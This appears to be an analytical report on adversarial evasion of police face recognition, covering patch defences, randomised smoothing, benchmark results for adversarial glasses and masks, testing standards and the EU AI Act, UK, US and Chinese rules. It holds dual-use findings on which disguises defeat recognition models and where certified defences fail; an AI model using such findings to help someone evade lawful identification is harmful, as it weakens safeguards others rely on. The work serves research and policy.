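Glasses, stickers and printed masks strongly alter one part of the image and leave the rest unchanged, so a defence can work by preventing any small area from determining the result. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes PatchGuard, which uses networks whose internal features each depend on only a small piece of the image. A patch can then corrupt only a limited number of features, which the defence tries to exclude.

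PatchCleanser, a related method, runs the model on the image repeatedly, each time with a blank square covering a different part. The squares are large enough, and their positions close enough together, that at least one hides the patch completely wherever it is. If the model's answers disagree, PatchCleanser adds a second square to find out which answer to trust.

The proof assumes that the model names the unaltered image correctly under every possible pair of squares. If an attacker then adds a patch, the square that hides it leaves only genuine pixels visible, so the answer stays correct whichever second square the program adds. If the model gives a wrong answer under some other square, adding the square that hides the patch corrects it. The program can therefore always tell a correct answer from a wrong one by checking whether any second square changes it.

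*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) improved this method by training the model on partly covered signs. For a patch covering 2.4% of the image, the share of signs with a proof rose from 1.7% to 53.5% in one network and from 4.8% to 60% in another. Ordinary accuracy with the defence fell by only 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. But the defence had to run the model 666 times per image, once for each way to place one or two squares in 36 positions. In both networks, at least 40% of signs still had no proof.

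Faces would be harder to protect. The 2016 glasses covered about 6% of the image, whereas *CertMask* (2025), another certified method, used patches of at most 3%. A blank area big enough to hide the glasses would also hide the eyes and the bridge of the nose. Petrelli and colleagues' disguises were effective because they concealed this region. A model might recognize a traffic sign from half of it, but identifying one person among thousands without the eye region is much harder.

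Developers can also use adversarial training against patches. In a method called DOA, the training program places a rectangle with an adversarial pattern on each face, where it does particular damage. An earlier study had found that this greatly improved one model's resistance to glasses. Tong and colleagues retrained five models with DOA and attacked them with glasses, stickers and masks. Masks still succeeded against four of them in more than 70% of cases. Against the fifth, FaceNet, the success rate of masks fell from 100% to 24%, but DOA was considerably less effective on this model against glasses and stickers. Against the semantic edits of 2026, models trained with DOA mostly did slightly worse than models with no defence.

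### Several sensors, models or frames

Vassilev and colleagues report that combining several kinds of input does not by itself make a model more robust. A thermal camera, for example, gives a system information that a printed pattern may not affect, but an attack on one input can mislead the combined model even when the others are unaltered. Researchers have also built attacks on several inputs at once, and adversarial training takes more computation with every combination of inputs it has to cover.

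An operator could also run several recognition models on the same image. Yang and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer less easily between models with different designs and training methods. In the 2026 tests, how well an attack transferred depended on its type. One type of edit left a transformer with 49% correct matches when calculated on that model, but with 90% to 97% when calculated on the older convolutional networks. The other type reduced accuracy by similar amounts on all seven models, typically within 5 to 15 percentage points of the reduction on the model used to calculate it. A second model would therefore help a lot against the first type but very little against the second.

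Pooling evidence from many video frames has a similar limit. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks that alter a few frames from attacks that alter all of them. Pooling works well against attacks on a few frames, but it helps less against adversarial glasses, which appear in every frame that shows the wearer's face.

How the system pools scores across frames also matters. Suppose a disguise lowers a woman's average similarity score to 0.30, the match threshold is 0.40, and scores for single frames vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.10. About 16% of frames then exceed the threshold. If the system averages the scores of 25 independent frames, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.10 / √25 = 0.02, and the average almost never reaches 0.40. If it uses only the highest of the 25 scores, the chance of a match is about 99%.

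Averaging match scores across frames reduces errors caused by chance, such as a blurred frame, but it also dilutes the occasional frame in which a disguise fails. Using the highest-scoring frame instead catches more evaders but, as with the corridor masks, gives every stranger more chances to set off a false alert. The operator must then either accept a higher false positive rate or raise the threshold, which lets some of the evaders through again.

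### Randomised smoothing and its radius

Randomised smoothing is the best-known way to certify large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gave the method its current form. The method adds different random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each and returns the most frequent answer. A small deliberate change to the image can shift the proportions of the answers only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

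*Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) gives the size of the safe region, called the certified radius, as:

*R* = (*σ* / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Here *σ* (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*A is the probability of the most frequent answer, and *p*B is the probability of the second most frequent. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In practice the program estimates the probabilities from samples and uses cautious bounds for them. According to *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), the standard version abstains when it can't show that the most frequent answer has a probability of at least one half.

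Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, the noise is 0.5, and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, the radius is about 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. No change can alter the answer if its total size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness, is below 0.64.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Glasses that cover 6.5% of it change about 9,784 of them. If each changes by 0.3, the total size is:

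√(9,784 × 0.3²) ≈ 29.7

This is about 46 times the certified radius, so the certificate doesn't cover glasses. It covers a change of 0.3 to each of only four values, or of less than half a brightness level to each of the 150,528. To certify a change of 29.7 with the same probabilities, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 23, on a scale where the whole range from black to white is 1, and no face would be recognisable under that much noise.

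The image might still be robust to glasses, because a change outside the radius doesn't necessarily alter the answer, but the certificate provides no evidence either way.

Adapting smoothing to face recognition takes further work, because a watchlist search has no fixed list of answers to vote on. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) extended the method to templates, again for small changes. The 2022 study of semantic robustness tried to certify robustness to changes in visible facial features, within limits that preserved the person's identity. It found the certified accuracy "remarkably low", although the same models had resisted its attacks well. The paper concludes that stronger attacks could fool the models, but failing to certify a model doesn't prove that such attacks exist.

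Certified face models can also fail against attacks that their certificates don't cover. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025), a certified model was vulnerable to artificially generated faces that adversarially trained models resisted. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that smoothing works on large images, but that several studies point to an inherent trade-off with accuracy.

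### What benchmarks of face models have found

Besides testing DOA, the 2021 evaluation by Tong and colleagues measured how much attackers gain from knowing different parts of a system. The researchers adapted five models to recognise 100 people and added glasses with calculated patterns to digital photographs. The table shows how often dodging succeeded.

| Model | Attacker knows nothing | Knows the training data | Knows the network's design | Knows both |
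|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 23% | 28% | 70% | 99% |
| FaceNet | 13% | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| ArcFace, small | 6% | 6% | 44% | 100% |
| ArcFace, medium | 9% | 12% | 44% | 99% |
| ArcFace, large | 3% | 3% | 26% | 98% |

Attackers gained a great deal from knowing the model's design but hardly anything from knowing its training data. An attacker who knew both could rebuild the model and nearly always succeeded. A supplier may therefore help attackers more by naming the standard network it uses than by publishing its list of training photographs.

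The results were worse for models that compare templates, as a watchlist system does. Glasses designed without knowledge of the system succeeded 79% of the time against VGGFace and 54% against FaceNet, compared with 23% and 13% when the same two networks chose from a fixed list of 100 names. Each test used only 100 photographs and nobody wore the glasses, so they would probably succeed less often in front of a camera. Even so, the gap suggests that experiments with short lists of names can understate the risk to a police system.

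Later benchmarks have tested newer models and attacks, but none has found a type of network that is safe. The strongest edits by Shapira and colleagues reduced correct matches across seven models to an average of about 46% in one set of photographs and 37% in the other. The only transformer of the seven scored 52.6% in the first set, barely ahead of the best convolutional network. Cools, Maathuis and van Oers (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, tested patches on four transformers trained to tell whether a picture contains a person. The patches succeeded between 40% and 99.97% of the time, depending largely on how the developers had pre-trained the network. Transformers resisted the painted stripes of Borsukiewicz and colleagues well, but they aren't necessarily robust to other patterns.

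It is hard to tell whether face models have become more robust since 2021, because the newer studies used different attacks, photographs and thresholds from the earlier ones. Vassilev and colleagues complain that the lack of reliable benchmarks routinely makes results impossible to compare. Research also lags behind newer models, since *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 40 papers and found that researchers had concentrated on classic ones. There is even less public evidence about the commercial products that police use now. Yang and colleagues tested two commercial services in 2020, from Microsoft and Tencent, and judged the robustness of both unacceptable.

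### Missing proofs and impossibility results

Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine learning algorithms. Organisations adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may break them. The certificates described above each cover a single image and a narrow range of changes, so they don't provide a comparable proof.

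Vassilev and colleagues also point to mathematical limits on what some defences can achieve. One is that no detector can reliably separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones if the two groups overlap. Images of faces can overlap in this way. If skilful makeup makes one woman look exactly like another, the camera may record an image that it could also have recorded of the second woman without makeup. Several of the other limits concern chatbots and have little bearing on face recognition.

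These results rule out a perfect defence against an attacker with no limits, but a system could still recognise nearly everyone in printed glasses, or force evaders to use disguises a police officer would notice. A product without a proof of robustness may still be hard to fool, but a buyer has to rely on tests to find out, and a good result applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried.

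Vassilev and colleagues argue that adversarial testing before deployment is still useful because it can block many attacks and make the rest require more effort or skill than most attackers have.

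## What current tests and laws require

None of the main rules in the European Union, Britain, the United States or China yet requires police to show, before using a street camera, that the system can recognise people who try to evade it. The EU's AI Act comes closest because it mentions adversarial examples, but that requirement will not apply until December 2027. Several established tests measure related abilities, but none covers everything that happens when a disguised person walks past a police van.

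### NIST's one-to-many test

NIST runs the best-known comparison of identification software. Developers, most of them commercial, submit prototypes as compiled programs that NIST can run but not inspect (NIST, 2020). Taking part is voluntary and there is no pass mark. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) used 26.6 million reasonably well controlled photographs of 12.3 million people, and three smaller sets of less controlled photographs.

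NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) writes the false negative identification rate as FNIR(*N*, *R*, *T*), where *N* is the number of people enrolled, *R* the number of candidates examined and *T* the threshold. Setting *T* to 0 gives a retrospective search without a threshold, and any higher value gives a search like a live system's.

Suppose NIST searches for 1,000 enrolled people. The right person is among the top 20 candidates in 990 searches but scores above the threshold in only 950. The false negative rate is 1% for an investigator who looks at all 20 candidates and 5% for a live camera that reports only matches above the threshold, so a buyer of a live system needs the second figure.

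The 2020 evaluation used frontal mugshots, profile views and webcam photographs. Profile views are difficult for the software, but the people in them were not wearing disguises chosen to defeat it. Accuracy on such pictures has since improved. The supplier IDEMIA reported first place in every mugshot test, including one against 12 million identities, and more than 40% fewer errors on visa photographs than its 2025 entry (ID Tech Wire, *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests*, 2026). A police force can use these results to choose accurate software, but they come from zero-effort tests, which don't show how the software performs when somebody wears patterned glasses to fool it.

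### How the international standard scores an attack

ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the standard numbered 30107-3, sets out how to test software that tries to notice masks, photographs and other presentation attacks. Such a detector can make two kinds of error:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one kind that the detector takes for normal use.
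- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of normal uses that it takes for attacks.

An example in the standard shows why testers report the APCER separately for each kind of attack. In the example, two detectors are each tested 100 times against each of ten kinds of attack.

| | Missed, first nine kinds | Missed, tenth kind | Average missed | Worst APCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
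| System 1 | 0% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| System 2 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

System 1 has the better average, but an attacker who learns of the tenth kind can get past it every time.

These two rates describe only the detector. To score a whole system, including the face comparison, the standard uses four others:

| | Attacker wants to pass as someone else | Attacker wants to hide their identity |
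|---|---|---|
| Verification | IAPAR: share of attacks the system accepts | CAPRR: share of attacks the system rejects |
| Identification | IAPIR: share in which the system returns the target's identity | CAPNIR: share in which it does not return the attacker's identity |

The most important rate for a police van is CAPNIR, the concealer attack presentation non-identification rate. ISO/IEC gives the example of a blocklist, where someone may want the system to return no name so that no operator looks at them.

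Suppose volunteers on a watchlist wear patterned glasses and walk past a camera 100 times. The detector flags 20 of the faces as attacks, and the system discards them. The recognition model then matches 40 of the remaining 80. The APCER is 80%, because the detector missed 80 attacks, and the CAPNIR is 60%, because the system failed to identify the volunteer on 60 walks.

Suppose the supplier improves the detector until it flags 90 of the 100 faces. The APCER falls to 10%, but only ten faces reach the recognition model, so the CAPNIR rises to at least 90%. Discarding a suspicious face keeps an attacker out at a locked door, but on a street it lets a wanted person walk on. The system would have to alert an officer to every flagged face instead, and the BPCER would then determine how many ordinary pedestrians were flagged by mistake.

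Although the standard includes rates for identification, suppliers mostly use it for verification, meaning one-to-one checks such as those for unlocking a phone or opening a bank account online. In these checks, one person faces one sensor at close range, and a tester can repeat the same attack many times. The main addition in the 2023 edition is a verification measure that adds the share of attacks accepted to the share of legitimate users rejected, so that a product can't look secure just by turning people away. If a product accepts 4% of attacks and rejects 3% of legitimate users, the combined figure is 7%.

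The results of such tests are hard to generalize. Nobody can list every possible disguise, so ISO/IEC warns against assuming that error rates for one set of attacks apply to another. Even slight changes to the hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless, and another laboratory may get different results. The standard describes how to test but sets no pass mark. A supplier can truthfully say that a laboratory tested its product to ISO/IEC 30107-3 even if nobody has tried a disguise on it at the distance of a street camera.

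### Masks, morphs and injected video

NIST's 2023 evaluation of presentation attack detection was more relevant to street surveillance because it included people trying to avoid recognition as well as people trying to impersonate others. It tested 82 programs from 45 developers on nine kinds of attack, from a photograph held up to the camera to sophisticated masks. Some programs detected two or three kinds well, but none detected them all. NIST measured whether the software detected the attack but did not test whether a recognition model could still identify the person.

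NIST also tests software that looks for morphs, the blended photographs that can match two people. Its 2025 guidance reports that, at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs, the best detectors that examine a single photograph caught up to 100% of morphs made with a program used in their training, but some caught well under 40% when the program was unfamiliar. Detectors that also had a second, trustworthy photograph of the person were more consistent, catching 72% to 90%. These tests could help an official who checks photographs before adding them to a database, but they don't cover the faces of people walking past a camera.

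European standards bodies published a technical specification in 2024, CEN/TS 18099, for attacks that feed false video into a system in place of the camera's own. It covers enrolment and verification, for instance when a fraudster replaces the picture from a phone's camera while opening an account. Some of its methods might be useful for hijacked street cameras, but it was not written for them.

| Test or standard | Deliberate attack | Relevance to a person walking past a street camera |
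|---|---|---|
| NIST one-to-many | No | Ordinary accuracy only, mostly on still photographs |
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Yes | Has a suitable measure, CAPNIR, but no required street test |
| NIST presentation attack detection | Yes | Includes disguises, but not the final identification |
| NIST morph detection | Yes | Concerns the stored photograph only |
| CEN/TS 18099 | Yes | None, because the attack bypasses the lens |

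To measure its own CAPNIR, a police force would have to commission a trial like Mansfield's, with some volunteers in disguise.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates artificial intelligence systems according to the risks they pose (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance without their active involvement. Systems that only verify a claimed identity are outside this category. The Act therefore regulates street identification more strictly than the one-to-one checks that most attack tests cover.

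Article 15, which the European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces in full, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Paragraph 4 deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 deals with attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It lists the attacks that suppliers must address where appropriate:

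- manipulation of the training data (data poisoning)
- manipulation of pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)
- inputs designed to make the model err (adversarial examples or model evasion)
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

For each of these, suppliers need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial causes of wrong outputs from natural ones, such as a change in a system's operating conditions. Paragraph 4 roughly covers the natural causes and paragraph 5 the adversarial ones. A scarf worn against the cold would therefore fall under paragraph 4, and glasses with a pattern calculated to fool the system under paragraph 5.

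The wording leaves some cases open. A pedestrian needs no permission to appear in front of a street camera, so a lawyer could dispute whether she is "unauthorised", though the list would make little sense if it excluded people who deliberately fool the model. A supplier's employee who plants a backdoor may not be a third party. Deleting a name from the watchlist doesn't change the training data, so the general duty in paragraph 5 covers this attack, but the paragraph's list does not.

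A bigger limitation is that Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds. A system that misses 30% of people wearing printed glasses might or might not be appropriate, depending on the circumstances and the risks. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks, but the article sets no deadline. Article 13 should make test results visible to buyers, because it requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the supplier has tested the system.

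### From 2026 to 2027, and for some systems to 2030

These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, citing late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. It did not change the text of Article 15.

A supplier that has put at least one unit of a model on the market before the new date can go on selling identical units without meeting the requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force that buys a face recognition system in 2027 could therefore use it for about three years before Article 15 applied. A private operator would face no final deadline for an unchanged design, if data protection law allowed it to use such a system at all.

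This exemption could discourage suppliers from fixing weaknesses. Suppose a supplier learns in 2028 that printed masks defeat its model, and retrains the model to resist them. If the retraining counts as a significant change of design, the supplier has to meet all the requirements at once, whereas it would keep the exemption if it left the weakness alone. The amendment does not settle whether retraining counts.

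The European Union also linked Article 15 to the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products. A system that meets certain conditions in that law also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This saves suppliers from proving the same thing twice, but it is not meant to exempt a product with good passwords and encryption from addressing evasion. The supplier's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act must cover the protection that Article 15 requires.

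### The unfinished standard

Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into something a laboratory can check. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews a standard after the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC publish it, and lists it in the EU's Official Journal if it accurately reflects the law. Authorities then presume that a supplier who follows the standard complies with the corresponding part of the Act.

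One standard, EN 18286, has been published and listed. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its listing to 14 October 2026. The standard covers how a supplier organises quality management, so meeting it doesn't show whether a camera recognises someone in disguise. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal, describes separate standards on cybersecurity and the accuracy of computer vision as still in development.

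The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), is the relevant one for evasion. It has a section on preventing and detecting model evasion and another on adversarial testing, with clauses on choosing relevant attacks, on what the attacker is assumed to know and on acceptance criteria.

The draft's definitions may cause problems. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" compared with a typical one. The 2016 glasses covered only about 6% of the image but changed those pixels strongly, so a supplier could argue that they don't meet this definition. The draft's definition of model evasion is much wider and includes any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, which would cover the glasses and probably skilful makeup.

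CEN-CENELEC also states in the draft that nobody can eliminate all the risks. It allows a supplier to replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another measure, if the supplier justifies the choice in its documentation. Suppliers of face recognition could use this clause often, because many defences against patches have performed poorly.

iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as the expected publication date. The quality management standard took about three months from adoption to listing. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would be listed in April 2027, leaving suppliers less than eight months to test their products against it.

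The standard will also affect who does the testing. Under Article 43 of the Act, a supplier of biometric identification that fully applies listed standards may assess its own product. Without such standards, it needs an outside assessor, which for systems intended for the police is the national market surveillance authority. Once the standards are complete, police forces could therefore buy systems whose resistance to evasion only the supplier has checked. If an authority later finds that a system does not meet the requirements, it can order corrections or take the system off the market, and the supplier risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

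### Limits on live identification

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited the police from using live biometric identification in public places, except to search for particular victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects of listed serious crimes. A member state must first permit such use in its own law, and the police then need approval for each use from a court or an independent authority. In urgent cases, they may start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours.

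Article 5 determines whether the police may search a crowd, and Article 15 determines how well the system must work when they do. Both must be satisfied, so neither a robust system nor a court's approval is enough on its own. Searches of recorded footage are outside Article 5's ban but are still high-risk, so Article 15 will apply to them too.

The exceptions make evasion more important because they limit live searches for suspects to serious cases, in which the suspect has more reason to wear a disguise. The court has to decide whether the search is necessary and proportionate, and could reasonably ask how likely the system is to find someone who expects cameras. Article 5 does not require the police to have measured that likelihood.

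### Britain, the United States and China

| | Deliberate evasion in the rules | Who tests | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, from December 2027 | Named in Article 15 | Supplier or outside assessor | Correction, withdrawal or fine |
| Britain | Not named; general duty to keep data processing secure | Laboratories hired by the authorities, for accuracy and bias | Court ruling, or action by the data protection regulator |
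| US federal agencies | Named in voluntary guidance | The agency | The agency must stop using the system, unless it grants a waiver |
| China | Not named; general security measures | The operator | Orders to correct, or fines under existing laws |

In December 2025, the Home Office opened a consultation on a legal framework for police use of face recognition and similar technologies, and proposed a new regulator to oversee that use. At the time, British police relied on their general powers and on human rights, equality and data protection law. The Data Protection Act 2018 requires them to protect their systems against interference, but sets no standard for recognising people in disguise.

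Equality law has had more effect on testing. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, partly because the force had not tried to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. The tests by Mansfield and the National Physical Laboratory have since measured differences in accuracy by race and sex in detail. No comparable ruling requires a force to find out how its software performs against dodging, which helps explain why Britain has good public figures on bias but none on dodging. A new regulator could close this gap if Parliament gave it the power to set testing standards.

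No federal US statute sets general rules for police use of face recognition. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It treats biometric identification by law enforcement as high-impact, so an agency must test the system before deployment, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. An agency that can't meet these conditions must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum exempts national security systems, and it does not bind the city and county police forces responsible for most of the known wrongful arrests.

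NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, names adversarial examples and data poisoning as common security concerns. An agency could test for both before deployment, but the framework is voluntary.

China's rules of June 2025 require organisations to assess the effects on people's privacy before using face recognition. Face recognition cameras in public places must be necessary for public security and carry a clear sign. Operators must protect face data with measures such as encryption, access control and intrusion detection. These rules address the theft of templates and attacks on the computers, but they do not require anyone to test whether the cameras still recognise a person who has altered their appearance.

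## Should robustness be required before deployment? The argument premise by premise

Police in the EU, Britain, the United States and China can still switch on a street camera without first testing it on people in disguise. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues recommended a much stricter standard, integrating "only those ML [machine learning] algorithms that are robust against evasion". The recommendation is one sentence near the end of their paper. It applies to machine learning in general and doesn't specify how robust an algorithm must be, who should check or whether the law should enforce the standard.

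Turning that sentence into a rule for surveillance cameras takes a longer argument:

1. Adding machine learning to a surveillance system enlarges its attack surface.
2. The people likely to attack the system can use the enlargement.
3. The resulting failures are serious.
4. It is possible to specify how robust a system must be and to test whether it is.
5. Requiring robustness before deployment works better than the alternatives.

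If all five premises hold, operators should not use a face recognition system until someone has shown that it is robust. Sharif and colleagues state the first premise explicitly and offer their printed glasses as evidence for the second. For the third, they warn that failures of technology can kill people. They don't argue for the last two, which are the most open to dispute.

### The larger attack surface

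When a station adds face recognition and keeps everything it had before, attackers gain options and lose none. But machine learning may not be the reason. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out that attackers can also fool hand-coded rules, and that camouflage and disguises deceive people.

They still see a reason to study learned models in particular, which can fail in ways unlike the past failures of people or ordinary software. Tests on ordinary data may not reveal these failures. A station manager who has employed guards for thirty years knows roughly how people get past them, but nobody has comparable experience with a model that a supplier retrained last month.

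Machine learning does widen the attack surface, but the growth also includes stolen templates, corrupted training data and false watchlist entries, which evasion robustness does not prevent. If that growth is the reason for a rule, the rule should be broader than the 2016 one.

### What likely attackers can do

A wanted person doesn't need a laboratory to evade face recognition. In the trial by Petrelli and colleagues, dusty goggles hid most of their wearers from the software once the database had grown. Sharif and colleagues first tried dodging recognition by the commercial service Face++ with glasses in random colours, which worked immediately on several images. They moved on to impersonation because dodging was too easy to be interesting.

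Groups have a further advantage. Gilmer and colleagues imagine several people who are all banned from an area and need to get only one of them inside. If ten people each have an independent 20% chance of getting past the cameras, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Yet the success of simple disguises can also be an argument against requiring robustness before deployment. Researchers have calculated patterns that could make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, but Gilmer and colleagues note that a vandal can knock the sign over, which requires no expertise and always works. Similarly, making a camera resistant to calculated patterns achieves little if a wanted man can pull up a scarf or take another street.

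This objection counts more against a narrow test than against the rule itself, because "evasion" includes goggles and scarves as well as calculated patterns. But no algorithm can recover features that the camera did not capture, so a workable rule must exclude some disguises. Gilmer and colleagues suggest a suitable limit for places with guards. Attackers may wear anything that leaves them looking like a real person with a mostly uncovered face, since guards can spot fully covered faces and deal with them. The limit would have to vary with the place and season, because a scarf that is normal in January would stand out in July.

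Whether an attack is useful also depends on the system. Sharif and colleagues write that an impersonation that works one time in six may be enough at a door that allows unlimited attempts, but may not be against surveillance.

### How serious the failures are

Evasion hides some of the people the police most want to find, and impersonation can lead officers to an innocent person. But a missed match usually leaves the police no worse off than they were without the camera. As far as anyone can tell, the publicly known wrongful arrests followed ordinary lookalike matches, so testing the system with people in disguise would probably not have prevented them.

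The harm grows when operators rely on the system. Suppose patrols used to find 30 of every 100 wanted people in a district, and the police replace them with cameras that find 89 of 100 in a zero-effort test. If most wanted people then learn to evade the cameras and the rate falls to 25, the district is worse off, and the police may not know it. A detective who treats the absence of an alert as evidence that a suspect stayed away makes the same mistake on a smaller scale.

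How serious a failure is therefore depends on what the operator gave up to adopt the system. When the system fails, a police force that kept its patrols loses part of the benefit the system added, but a force that cut them may end up with less protection than it had before.

### Whether anyone can specify and test robustness

The robustness of face recognition is unusually well defined for a problem in machine learning security. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that researchers studying image models can state the attacker's goal, limit the changes the attacker may make and count the wrong answers, while those studying chatbots often can't agree on what counts as a harmful answer. Tong and colleagues showed that face recognition can be tested just as clearly, by specifying each attack and what the attacker knows before measuring the result.

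Rando and colleagues write that the simplest form of robustness, resistance to small changes in the pixels, remains largely unsolved after a decade of research, and that many tests of defences still lack rigour. Resistance to one kind of change is also weak evidence of resistance to others. In 2018, the best defence for a model that reads handwritten digits had survived many attempts to break it with small changes. Gilmer and colleagues dropped the limit on the size of the changes and altered the background around each digit, leaving the digit easy to read. The defended model resisted none of these attacks. A cruder attack, which drew a random line across the image, typically needed six attempts to cause an error.

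If "robust" means that no disguise works, no current system qualifies, and requiring robustness would in effect ban deployment. Even without attacks, requiring a system never to accept a wrong identity can make it useless. In ordinary tests, Sharif and colleagues' 143-person model could meet that standard only with a threshold so high that it accepted just 41% of correct identities.

A lower pass mark avoids this, but then the result depends almost entirely on the mark chosen. Petrelli and colleagues tested the newer open-source model with 3,000 strangers in the database. If the rule had required it to identify 70% of the largest group of participants in each disguise, it would have failed on all seven disguises. With a mark of 50%, it would have failed on four, and with a mark of 15%, on none. The right mark depends on how serious a missed match is, which can't be determined in a laboratory.

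Supporters of the rule could accept that it amounts to a ban for now and reply that suppliers can end the ban by building more robust systems. This position is reasonable, but it differs from opposing face recognition as such. A ban based only on poor robustness would end once the systems became hard to evade, and many opponents of face recognition would want a ban most at that point.

Tests don't need to produce a perfect model to be useful. Gilmer and colleagues describe researchers who noticed that spammers were misspelling suspicious words and designed a filter to handle the misspellings. The filter could still fail in the worst case, but it made sense because the attack was common at the time. A test of street cameras could likewise begin with the disguises officers actually see.

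### Other ways to deal with the risk

An operator can add other safeguards to a system with a weak model. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World (2020)* recommends adapting established practices from computer security, because ordinary software also contains subtle bugs and code too large to understand fully. Encryption, access controls and human review reduce the damage from stolen data and false alerts, but they do much less to prevent dodging.

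**Monitoring after deployment.** Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender who has seen a particular attack can train a model on examples of it, whereas one who prepares in advance has to anticipate every attack. This gives monitoring an advantage over a rule that applies only before deployment. However, the operator first has to notice the attack, which is hard with dodging. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* warns that even a defender who notices something odd may be unable to tell an attack from a genuine but unfamiliar event. A force could get around this by regularly sending enrolled volunteers in disguise past its live cameras and counting the misses, which would amount to a robustness test after deployment.

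**Limits on use.** Britain has chosen this approach. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that on 4 November 2026 the government announced a planned law that would let police use face recognition only when officers believe that wanted people could be present. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the watchdog would also monitor compliance and enforce standards. In June, digital rights groups had asked for minimum human rights protections in the law, as Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports.

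Such limits reduce the number of people scanned and the harm from errors, but they don't help the camera recognise someone in disguise. *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), from the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plan and asks who will judge whether each technology works and how national technical standards will emerge. A robustness test would need an answer to both questions.

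A ban on face recognition removes the risk of evasion, and no one has to decide how robust a system must be. But police also lose every arrest the system would have produced. A ban can be partial, so campaigners can oppose live face recognition at protests without taking a position on its use at railway stations.

An operator can learn how many evaders the cameras miss only by testing the system with people in disguise. This is a good reason to test before deployment, when the operator can still decide not to buy, but a weaker reason to forbid every system that falls below a fixed mark, because safeguards and limits on use may make an imperfect system acceptable.

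### The case for being able to evade

A missed match, which the argument so far has treated as a failure, protects someone with a good reason to stay anonymous. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) observes that a face recognition system can't tell whether a person in a mask is a protester or a bank robber. A defence that exposes the robber therefore also exposes the protester. The paper concludes that people who secure these systems also decide who will be able to resist them.

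In 2020, Albert and colleagues described how an arms race could make surveillance more intrusive. Protesters cover their faces, so the state adopts software that can recognize covered faces. The protesters turn to adversarial clothing and then to printed glasses, and the state responds to each. Finally, the state identifies people by their irises or the way they walk instead of their faces. Albert and colleagues conceded that this might seem far-fetched, but the first step has since happened. The ACLU of Florida's *In today’s world of constant surveillance* reports that during the pandemic, face recognition became much better at identifying people in partial masks.

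Attacks on a system can also help hold its operator to account. Albert and colleagues mention membership inference, a way to find out whether a particular photograph was in a model's training data. A person could use the result to decide whether to sue the company that collected the photograph. Hardening the model would remove this source of evidence, but a legal right to inspect the training data could provide the same evidence without leaving the model open to other attackers.

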